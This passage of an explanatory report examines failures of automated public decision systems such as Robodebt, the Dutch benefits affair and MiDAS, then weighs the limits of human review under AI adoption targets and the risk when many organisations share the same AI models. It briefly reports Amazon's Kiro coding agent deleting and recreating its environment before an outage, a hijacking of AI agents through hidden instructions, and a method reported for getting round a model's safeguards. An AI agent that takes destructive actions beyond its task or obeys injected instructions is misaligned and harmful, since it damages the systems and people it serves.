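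The tax office also kept a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people. This list was separate from the childcare risk model, so 270,000 is not the number of parents harmed in the benefits affair. For more than six years, the tax office often wrongly labelled people on the list as fraudsters, the authority's chairman said in Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The list had no legal basis, and the tax office did not involve its own privacy supervisor early on, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. The authority fined the tax office a second time, €3.7 million, over the blacklist, but the fines do not measure the parents' losses.

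### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid US$47 million for MiDAS, a system that decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. When MiDAS found a conflict in someone's records, it could open a case, establish an overpayment and a fraud penalty, and send the person a questionnaire (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023). A questionnaire is a poor way to establish intent, which fraud requires.

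MiDAS ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. Because of a fault in importing data, it often accused people of fraud on incomplete information, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The 93 per cent error rate comes from a state review published in December 2016. It applies only to fraud cases that the computer decided, not to all benefit claims (Associated Press, 2017).

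The agency could have found a fault this common by checking ten typical fraud findings by hand, because about nine of them would probably have been wrong. The military system's hypothetical mistake, which occurs once in every 1,000 uses, would be much harder to find.

Appeals were another warning to the agency. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, and judges sided with the agency in only 21 per cent of non-fraud cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Lawyers and claimants travelled to fraud hearings only to see the cases dismissed. In the autumn of 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. A second audit the next spring found that the agency still needed to explain its accusations more clearly to the people it accused, according to FOX 17's *New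 state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

Government Technology reports at least 20,000 false accusations, whereas the news site Bridge Michigan says the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. The higher number may come from later reviews of more cases. The state agreed to reforms in 2017, paid US$20 million to settle a class action in 2022, and then awarded a US$78 million contract to replace MiDAS. The agency also made the opposite mistake of checking too few people. An audit found that it removed fraud controls from the system during the pandemic.

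### How much of this was haste?

The best-documented case of haste is Australia's Robodebt scheme. A cabinet committee considered the proposal on 25 March 2015, and the scheme began 14 weeks later, on 1 July. In a preface quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found it remarkable "how rushed its implementation was". The commission accepted that tight timetables are common in budgets but found this one too short for such a large and complicated scheme.

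But another year of testing would have helped only if the people in charge had been willing to act on the results. The department already had the legal advice and the 95 per cent figure when the committee met. A deadline in 2015 also does not explain why the scheme was still running in 2019.

Haste explains the other two cases less well. The Dutch tax office kept nationality data for years after it should have deleted them, which looks more like neglect. Michigan may have launched MiDAS too soon, but its greater mistake was to let the system run without anyone checking the results.

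| Possible cause | Robodebt | Dutch affair | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haste | The commission found that the timetable was too short | Weak evidence; the practices lasted for years | Possible, but less clear than the lack of checks |
| Unlawful policy | The law based benefits on fortnightly income | The tax office had no right to use the nationality data | Less clear; the state settled a class action |
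| Pressure to save money or catch fraud | Ministers wanted large savings | The tax office wanted to stamp out fraud | The state designed the system to find fraud |
| Discriminatory profiling | Not the main fault, though averaging hurt irregular earners most | Second nationality raised suspicion | Not the main fault |
| Burden on claimants | People had to explain old wages or face a debt | Parents had to fight the tax office in court | People had to answer a questionnaire and then appeal |
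| Removal of staff | The department wanted to avoid human involvement | Less clear | The state designed the system to run without human oversight |

In Australia, the savings target did more damage than the timetable, although the two are hard to separate. Once the savings were in the budget, stopping the scheme would have left a shortfall. Managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money they expected to save. When critics accused the department of a 20 per cent error rate, the two sides argued about the one letter in five that had not led to a debt. Neither side's percentage showed how many of the debts from the other 80 per cent of letters were real.

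The expected savings also depended on removing staff. In the online phase, which began in July 2016, the commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people of them, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary workers to handle enquiries.

Putting people back into the process did not fix Robodebt. In the first year, staff handled cases by hand and still used averages. In early 2017 the minister restored a manual step before averaging, but the department kept raising false debts for more than two years. Even an employee without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, would have produced the same wrong debts by following the same rule. In Michigan, a person who looked at the missing information might well have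 noticed that there was no case. Human review is therefore more useful against bad data than against a bad rule, unless reviewers have the power to reject the rule.

### What these cases can show about adoption races

None of these governments rushed to automate benefits before another country did, so the cases cannot show that international rivalry makes governments rush. They are evidence that an agency under pressure from above can ignore tests and warnings. The Australian case is the strongest evidence of this because the commission could read the emails.

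These cases also show that a government can rush without a foreign rival. In the earlier two-state example, officials rushed on their own if they ignored enough of the harm to other people. Robodebt fits this well, because the government budgeted for billions in savings while recipients bore most of the harm until they sued. An adoption race could add to this pressure by making delay look like a loss to the nation, but we can't tell from these cases how much it would add.

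These cases were investigated and became famous because they went badly, so they also can't show how often hurried automation fails. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper*, which draws on the Robodebt investigation, argues that well-managed automation can make decisions more accurate, consistent and transparent. To measure the effect of rivalry, researchers would need to compare similar systems, including successful ones, in agencies with and without a deadline tied to a foreign competitor.

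### Would a language model's mistakes be easier to correct?

Many governments are now adding language models to the same kind of office. These models fail differently from the older systems, and in some ways their mistakes would be harder to find and correct.

| | Fixed rules, as in Robodebt | Statistical score, as in the Dutch affair | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a decision | Anyone with the rule and the data can repeat the calculation | Experts can examine the indicators and their effect on the score | Experts can test the model, but cannot easily read off why it gave an answer |
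| Consistency | The same data give the same result | The same data give the same score until someone retrains the model | The answer can change with the wording, on a second attempt or after an update |
| Appeal | The claimant can challenge the sum and the rule | The claimant may not know that a score led to the investigation | The claimant may have only a conversation, with no formal decision to challenge |

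People could demonstrate Robodebt's errors. A recipient with her payslips could show where the A$5,200 came from and why it was false. The software followed fixed rules, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) as calling it "extremely rigid". The commission recommended that governments publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them.

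That would help less with a language model. If the benefits office published its housing chatbot's instructions, an expert could see that they described the pension rules correctly and still not know why the chatbot misapplied them to the widow. Publishing the model's weights would let the expert run more tests but would not reveal a readable rule. The expert could ask the chatbot for its reasons, but its explanation may not match how it arrived at the answer. The office would need to keep the whole conversation, the documents the chatbot used and the exact version of the model.

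Rigid software also makes the same mistake for everyone in the same position. This is why Robodebt harmed so many people, but it also meant that one legal argument applied to most of them. Once the government stopped averaging, it could search its records for debts based on averages and refund them. A language model might give one widow the right answer and another the wrong one because they phrased the question differently. Each wrong answer could then look like an isolated mistake, and the office would have no single rule to search for to find the other victims.

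People who never learn of a mistake are the hardest to help. Robodebt recipients at least received a demand for money, and a bill for A$5,200 is hard to ignore. A widow who never applies because a chatbot gave her a wrong answer gets no letter to alert her to the error. Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled against Robodebt on the tribunal, asks in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) how citizens would discover that automation might be the flaw in a decision.

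Language models have advantages too. Robodebt could not interpret a letter explaining that someone had changed jobs in March. A language model could read that letter and a photographed payslip, detect that the dates conflict with the employer's report, and request clarification. The older systems left claimants to do the explaining, and a good chatbot could reduce that work.

An office could get much of this benefit without letting the model decide. The model would collect the dates and amounts, the claimant would confirm them, and ordinary software would apply a published rule. If the model misread A$200 as A$2,000, the claimant could see the error in the letter and correct it. This would keep the calculation open to challenge in court, though it would not protect her from an unlawful rule.

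Someone outside the office should also test the system, because individual appeals reveal inconsistent answers slowly. The commission recommended that Australia consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and usability. In November 2023 the government said it would consider this, along with a legal framework for automation, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Such a body could put the widow's case to a chatbot a hundred times in different words and count the wrong answers, which no claimant could do herself.

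## Can human checking keep up when organisations are ordered to adopt AI?

Most government safeguards for AI depend on a person checking its output. OMB requires suitable human oversight of high-impact AI, China's guidelines limit AI to a supporting role, and the EU will require trained people who can overrule a high-risk system. Whether these people can do the job depends on how much they have to check and how much time they have.

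Suppose a caseworker at a benefits office has 20 hours a week to check letters before they go out. If there are 400 letters, she has three minutes for each. The office then orders its staff to draft letters with AI, and the number of letters doubles to 800. Her hours stay the same, so she now has 90 seconds for each. If she needs a minute to open the claimant's file, her time to compare the letter with the file falls from two minutes to 30 seconds.

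Usage targets can make a caseworker's checking worse. If managers judge staff by how much they use AI, rejecting a draft and writing her own letter hurts her figures, while accepting a doubtful draft has no consequences for her unless someone discovers the mistake. The Pentagon, for example, will base future funding partly on how much people use tools such as GenAI.mil. Staff cuts also leave fewer people to check, and those who go may be the ones who knew that foreign pensions often cause mistakes.

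Companies have issued such orders too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites Shopify, which made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Neither company was racing another country, but an order from a chief executive can put the same pressure on staff as one from a minister who fears a rival.

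Hurried reviewers are also more prone to automation bias, or over-reliance on machines. A 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the armed forces, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed this over-reliance to how people divide their attention. A reviewer who has to check twice as many letters has less attention for each.

Language models may also make checking harder because they write well. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that reviewers of scientific papers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, and that this worked while writing well took effort. Similarly, a caseworker could once treat bad writing in a letter as a sign of other mistakes, but an AI draft reads just as smoothly when it misstates the pension rules.

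### A software company that doubled its output

He and colleagues studied an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the software, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the shared code. If a merged change causes trouble, a developer can revert, or undo, it.

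The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. To remove influences that affected everyone, they subtracted the change in output over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same.

| Measure | Before the order | April 2026 |
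|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Pull requests with an AI review | About 19 per cent | About 84 per cent |
| Pull requests merged | 91 per cent | 85 per cent |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not explain all of that increase. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output to 1.46 times what it would have been otherwise, and some stricter methods gave smaller and less certain effects. The order to adopt AI changed little at first, and output grew mostly as developers gained months of experience with the tools.

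Developers do not seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers could not measure how useful the additional code was.

Reviewers could not keep up. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

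For every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, it now produced 310. By a rough calculation from the shares in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

### What the stable quality measures leave out

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. Reverts declined slightly as a share of pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

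The merge rate is the weakest of these measures, because it can rise when reviewers or software approve changes with less scrutiny. Reverts are a better measure, but they count only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. A security hole may stay in the code for years, and code that works today may be hard for the next developer to understand. The researchers did not have data on outages or other incidents, so they cannot rule out that quality fell.

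The number of errors can also rise while the error rate stays the same. If one change in a hundred is faulty, 100 changes contain about one fault and 310 contain about three. Customers experience the total number of faults, which the error rate alone does not show.

The study also cannot show whether the order weakened review more than voluntary adoption would have, because it has no comparison company without an order. The company paid for AI tools without limits, which made conditions unusually favourable. The gain from adopting AI was about 44 per cent in newer parts of the code, but a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in parts from before 2022. Governments with old computer systems may therefore get less extra output than the company did.

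A benefits office would also notice fewer of its mistakes, because a wrong letter does not crash the way faulty software can.

### How well doctors catch an AI's mistakes

The company's records show how often people reviewed AI's work, but not how well they could spot its mistakes. Two recent experiments with doctors tested this more directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM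 Clinician, a medical journal's summary service.

Doctors given sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9 per cent for their reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. The flawed recommendations therefore lowered the doctors' scores even though the doctors were trained, had over 12 minutes per case and didn't have to use the chatbot.

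However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the difference may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice misleading the second.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by having 46 doctors who worked in dermatology each answer alone first. The doctors then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. The AI's help was clearly useful on average, raising their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

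The danger was that a convincing citation often led doctors to give up a correct answer. In 48 cases the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues point out that the doctors did not trust the AI blindly, since they rejected much of its bad advice. These are small numbers, and the doctors who saw support in the sources may have been less sure of themselves to begin with.

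Wrong AI output seems to have caused harm less often in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which tested an AI system for examining lung tissue. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted a harmful wrong answer in 12 of those. That is 0.2 per cent of all readings, but about a tenth of those in which the system was wrong. Even the second rate is much better than in the dermatology experiment. One possible reason is that a pathologist can look at the tissue directly, whereas a doctor reading a chatbot's argument has to work out which part of it is false.

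### Amazon's outages

The best-known incidents at a company with a target for AI use happened at Amazon, which disputes that AI caused them. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business*.

In December 2025, engineers in Amazon's cloud division used Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, to make changes. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and a 13-hour outage followed, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blames "user error", saying that someone set the access permissions wrongly and that this could have happened with any tool. It says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions.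 Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that stopped shoppers from checking out for about six hours. An internal briefing note listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Someone deleted that reference before the staff meeting about the outages.

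Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon does not say which incident this was, so its account does not support blaming AI for the six-hour outage.

Amazon calls the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI" and blames its systems for letting one person's mistake have too wide an effect. This is partly fair, since a well-designed system limits the damage from any single mistake. But acting on a machine's wrong advice without checking it is a case of automation bias, so the company is describing a failure of human checking that AI helped to cause. Nobody has shown that the engineer used the tool because of the 80 per cent target.

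Staff cuts may also have contributed. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that engineers told the Financial Times they had to handle more urgent incidents as a result. Amazon denies that the cuts increased disruptions.

Techzine also reports that engineers below senior level now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no such rule. Such a rule would add work for experienced staff. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes a longstanding Amazon employee who already called the workload "untenable".

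*Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Amazon was telling engineers that using more AI did not necessarily mean better work. Tokens are the units of text in which suppliers measure AI use. The company's new guidelines for engineers put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026). This removes one reason to accept doubtful output, but it does not give anyone more time to check.

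### Can AI check AI?

The obvious response to a shortage of reviewers is to have software do more of the reviewing, as the company in He and colleagues' study did. This can work well for faults that have a clear test, such as a missing file or a sum that doesn't add up.

The best evidence on matters of judgment comes from reviews of scientific papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people who took part in a trial of AI reviews at AAAI, a large AI conference. About 54 per cent found the reviews useful, but 49 per cent said the AI reviews missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught.

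Adding more AI reviewers also helps less than adding more people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two humans. An AI and a human did so 5.1 per cent of the time, so a mixed panel keeps most of the variety of criticisms that an all-human panel would give.

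AI may be more useful for showing people where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each recommendation that was based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points. The benefits office could use a similar warning to choose which letters its caseworker reads most carefully, as long as she still reads the ones with a green light.

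### Sampling and checks scaled to risk

The caseworker could also read only some of the letters. Suppose that 80 of the 800 weekly letters refuse or reduce a benefit. She could spend ten minutes on each of these and on each of 40 letters chosen at random from the other 720. She would then spend her 20 hours reading 120 letters properly instead of skimming all 800.

Checking every refusal protects the people whom a mistake would hurt most. The random sample would catch only about one in 18 of the mistakes in the other letters before they went out, so it is mainly a way to measure quality. If she checks 300 sampled letters and finds no serious mistake, the office can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the other letters contain one. At 40 letters a week this takes about eight weeks, and she has to start again if the supplier changes the model.

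He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, to set targets for depth of review as well as output, and to keep track of what people no longer read. After the March outages, an Amazon executive reportedly planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

Scaling checks to risk works only if somebody classifies the risk correctly. A letter that only gives information would not count as a refusal, but it could still put a widow off applying. Agencies under pressure also have a reason to class more of their work as low-risk, as the reclassified American AI tools showed. The random sample can reveal harmful letters that the office had classed as harmless.

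### When a human in the loop is a real safeguard

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. To be a real safeguard, she needs time to check the output, access to the evidence behind it, enough knowledge of the work to recognise a mistake, and the freedom to reject the output without her manager counting it against her. Even then, she can only correct what her instructions allow. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff who handled cases by hand still had to apply the unlawful averaging rule.

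Without these conditions, the reviewer's approval mostly determines who gets blamed. Futian names an accountable supervisor for each of its "AI employees", but this doesn't show how many documents each supervisor handles or how often they reject one. A reviewer who checks in name only can even leave the public worse off, if her signature means that the EU's limits on automated decisions no longer apply.

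How often reviewers change the AI's output is some evidence of whether they are checking it, but a low rate could mean either that the AI is accurate or that nobody is reading. The office could find out by putting a few deliberate mistakes among the drafts, as the medical researchers did, and removing any the caseworker misses before the letters go out. If she catches nearly all of them at three minutes a letter but only half at 90 seconds, the office has to send fewer letters, read them selectively or hire another caseworker, regardless of its adoption target.

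## What risk arises when a whole economy relies on a few AI models?

If most of a country's offices, banks and hospitals use the same few AI models, or models that share the same faults, errors or outages can strike many of them at once. This is called a correlated failure, because the failures share a cause. A country that relies on such similar models has a monoculture, a term from farming, where a single disease can ruin a region that has planted one variety of crop. Shared faults also limit how well one model can check another. A benefits office that can't afford another caseworker might buy a second model to check the letters that the first one drafts, but the second helps only with mistakes that the first doesn't also make.

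Users of the same model can share three kinds of failure:

- **The same wrong answer.** Every office's chatbot misstates the rules on foreign pensions, so a widow who asks a second office gets the same mistake again.
- **The same security weakness.** An attacker who hijacks one office's AI agent with hidden instructions can reuse them on every office that runs the model.
- **The loss of a provider.** The model stops working for everyone because of an outage, a legal order or the supplier's decision to withdraw it.

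### Two checkers and 800 letters

Suppose the office has 800 letters a week and two AI checkers, each of which misjudges 5 per cent of them, or 40 letters. When only one is wrong, the two disagree and the caseworker can look at the letter herself. When both are wrong about the same letter, nothing alerts her. The share of letters on which both are wrong is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is each checker's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between the checkers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical.

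| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Letters a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25 per cent | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3.1 per cent | 25 |
| 1 (identical) | 5 per cent | 40 |

With independent errors, the second checker would flag 38 of the first one's 40 mistakes. At a correlation of 0.6 it flags only 15.

### How often different models make the same mistake

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some of the best current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted answers. On 400 pairs from one test set, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from a second set, the correlation was 0.60.

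Buying from different companies generally did little to reduce shared errors. On the first test set, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one was only 0.07, but the smaller models were wrong about a third of the time. A majority vote that included the smaller models did worse than the three leading models alone on the first test set but better on the second.

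Some of this correlation may come from the tests, because a wrong answer key makes every accurate model seem to fail on the same question. Some questions are also hard for every model. When Hossain and his colleagues used the smaller models' results to adjust for difficulty, the correlation among leading models barely changed on one set and fell slightly on the other. The cause hardly matters for the benefits office, since the widow gets a wrong letter even if both checkers fail only because complicated pensions are hard.

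Larger studies of older models have found similar results. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of the agreement could be due to wrong options that are plausible enough to mislead people too.

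Switching models also helps little where all of them are weak. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on Colombian law. The best model got 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, but when the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. The models could not look anything up, so they might answer better if given the legal texts. Without those texts, an office would need an expert to check the answers, whichever of the 15 models it used.

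Some results are more encouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found almost no correlation between Claude's errors and Gemini's (0.12), although eight other models correlated at 0.90 on average. The amount of overlap depends on the task and the models, so an office has to measure it rather than infer it from a supplier's name.

### Worse decisions without any breakdown

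Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when it works as intended. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own manager rank the candidates, or use a more accurate ranking that a single vendor offers to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

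If two firms use the same vendor's ranking, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. Its own manager could have given it an independent ranking instead. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is often a better bet than the second. The manager's independent opinion can therefore be worth more to the firm than the algorithm's extra accuracy.

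This example uses invented numbers and one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. A manager ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. The table shows the expected value of one firm's hire.

| | The other firm uses its manager | The other firm uses the algorithm |
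|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses its manager** | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it and get 6.18, although both would have got 6.21 by relying on their managers. The two states that rush to deploy in the earlier example fall into the same trap. But the loss is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm finds the best candidate about 61 per cent of the time. A perfect algorithm would give the two firms the two best candidates. The result also depends on firms competing for the same people, which benefits offices don't do.

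The people whom the algorithm judges may lose much more than the firms. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of outcome homogenization, in which the same people get a bad result from every organisation they deal with. The paper measures it by dividing the share of people who get a bad result everywhere by the share expected by chance. If two employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of the same applicants, 1 per cent would be expected to be rejected by both. If 4 per cent actually are, the measure is 4, even though each employer's own error rate is still 10 per cent.

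Bommasani and his colleagues expected that systems with shared parts would fail the same people more often. Sharing training data reliably had this effect on the three datasets they tried. Sharing an underlying model did not always have it, depending on how developers adapted the model. Adding a small layer on top of an unchanged model produced more shared failures than retraining the model. The models were much smaller than today's, but the finding suggests that offices using a chatbot unmodified will share more mistakes than offices that each adapt it.

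Kim and his colleagues simulated the effect on job applicants. Each firm ranked the same applicants with a language model chosen at random and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have got none. Competent human recruiters would also agree on rejecting some weak applicants, so not all of the 20 per cent were rejected in error.

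### What the CrowdStrike outage showed

A fault in ordinary software has already spread quickly through organisations that relied on the same supplier. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, so the disruption was out of proportion to their number. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many organisations had to repair their computers by hand, which took days.

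The customers had bought the software to make themselves safer, which was a reasonable choice for each of them. The fault did so much damage because it reached everyone at once. Releasing the update to a small group first would have exposed the fault, and CrowdStrike later promised to stage its updates this way.

A supplier that hosts an AI model could recover faster, because it can restore the old version for all its customers without anyone visiting their offices. But it first has to notice the fault, which is harder when a chatbot starts misstating the pension rules than when a computer crashes and shows a blue screen. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this advisory group said in February that financial firms may have limited control over suppliers' changes, which often come at short notice.

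### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 many customers lost an AI model overnight because of a legal order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

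The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed only routine security work that several weaker models could also do. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, but the episode shows how a security weakness can cause users to lose a provider. The trade body UK Finance warns of the same risk in banking, where shutting down one shared service as a precaution could disrupt many firms.

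The harm was probably limited, because Fable 5 was only three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. An order against a model that offices had relied on for two years would do more damage, especially where they had let their experienced staff go. A British council would also have lost access because of an American security decision it had no say in.

### How concentrated is the market?

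According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), applications in health care, finance and education are built on a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the world's financial system, found that financial firms often have to use the leading companies' models or go without generative AI, because building their own would take too much money and talent.

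In June 2026 the Bank of England's advisory group heard that concentration is greatest in models and computing power, where firms have few alternatives. That conclusion was based partly on a survey of people in the organisers' professional network, so it is weak evidence about the whole industry. The Financial Stability Board says that limited data make these dependencies hard to monitor. There is good reason to think the market is concentrated, but less evidence of how concentrated it is.

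In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, told the G20's finance ministers that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for global finance. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance* reports that he asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once or hits the technology they share.

Britain has begun to supervise some of the suppliers directly. In July the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as "critical third parties", which allows regulators to demand information from them, assess their resilience and enforce rules (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, 2026). Five additions in November brought the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third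 parties*, 2026). After the July designations, a parliamentary committee said the government might also need to designate specific AI firms (Mondaq, *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026).

These powers cover only services to the financial sector, so they would not directly protect a benefits office that uses the same cloud. They are also designed to keep services running, so regulators would have no outage to investigate if a chatbot stayed online but always gave wrong answers about foreign pensions.

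### What an adoption race adds

The AI market would probably be concentrated even without a race, because training a leading model is expensive. Each office also has good reasons to buy a popular product. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) makes this point about British finance, where choices that are sensible for each firm leave all of them exposed to the same failure.

A race can make this worse by giving offices less time to choose. An office that has to deploy AI this year will buy what its government has already approved and negotiated a price for. In the United States, that meant ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a dollar or less per agency. Prices that low make it hard for a smaller company to sell a more specialised alternative. Having three suppliers is much better than having one if a company goes offline, but it offers less protection against mistakes the models share, if Hossain and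 his colleagues' results also hold for office work.

Haste also discourages offices from preparing for a failure. Before switching to another model, staff have to test it on local cases and adjust their instructions. Keeping a telephone line open costs money and makes the savings from AI look smaller. An official judged by how soon the chatbot launches can postpone both, and nobody will notice until the chatbot stops working.

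Rivalry can also increase the variety of models worldwide, because a government that fears dependence on foreign technology may pay for domestic ones. But if that government tells all its offices to use the national model, that country still has a monoculture. Nobody seems to have measured whether countries under more competitive pressure rely on fewer models, so the effect of a race on concentration remains a plausible guess.

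### The case for sharing a model

Sharing a model has advantages. One expert team can test it more thoroughly than a thousand small offices can, which is part of the reasoning behind China's rule that counties should normally use their province's model. A supplier can also repair a hosted model for everyone at once. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Customers didn't have to install anything, but the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, which affects all of them.

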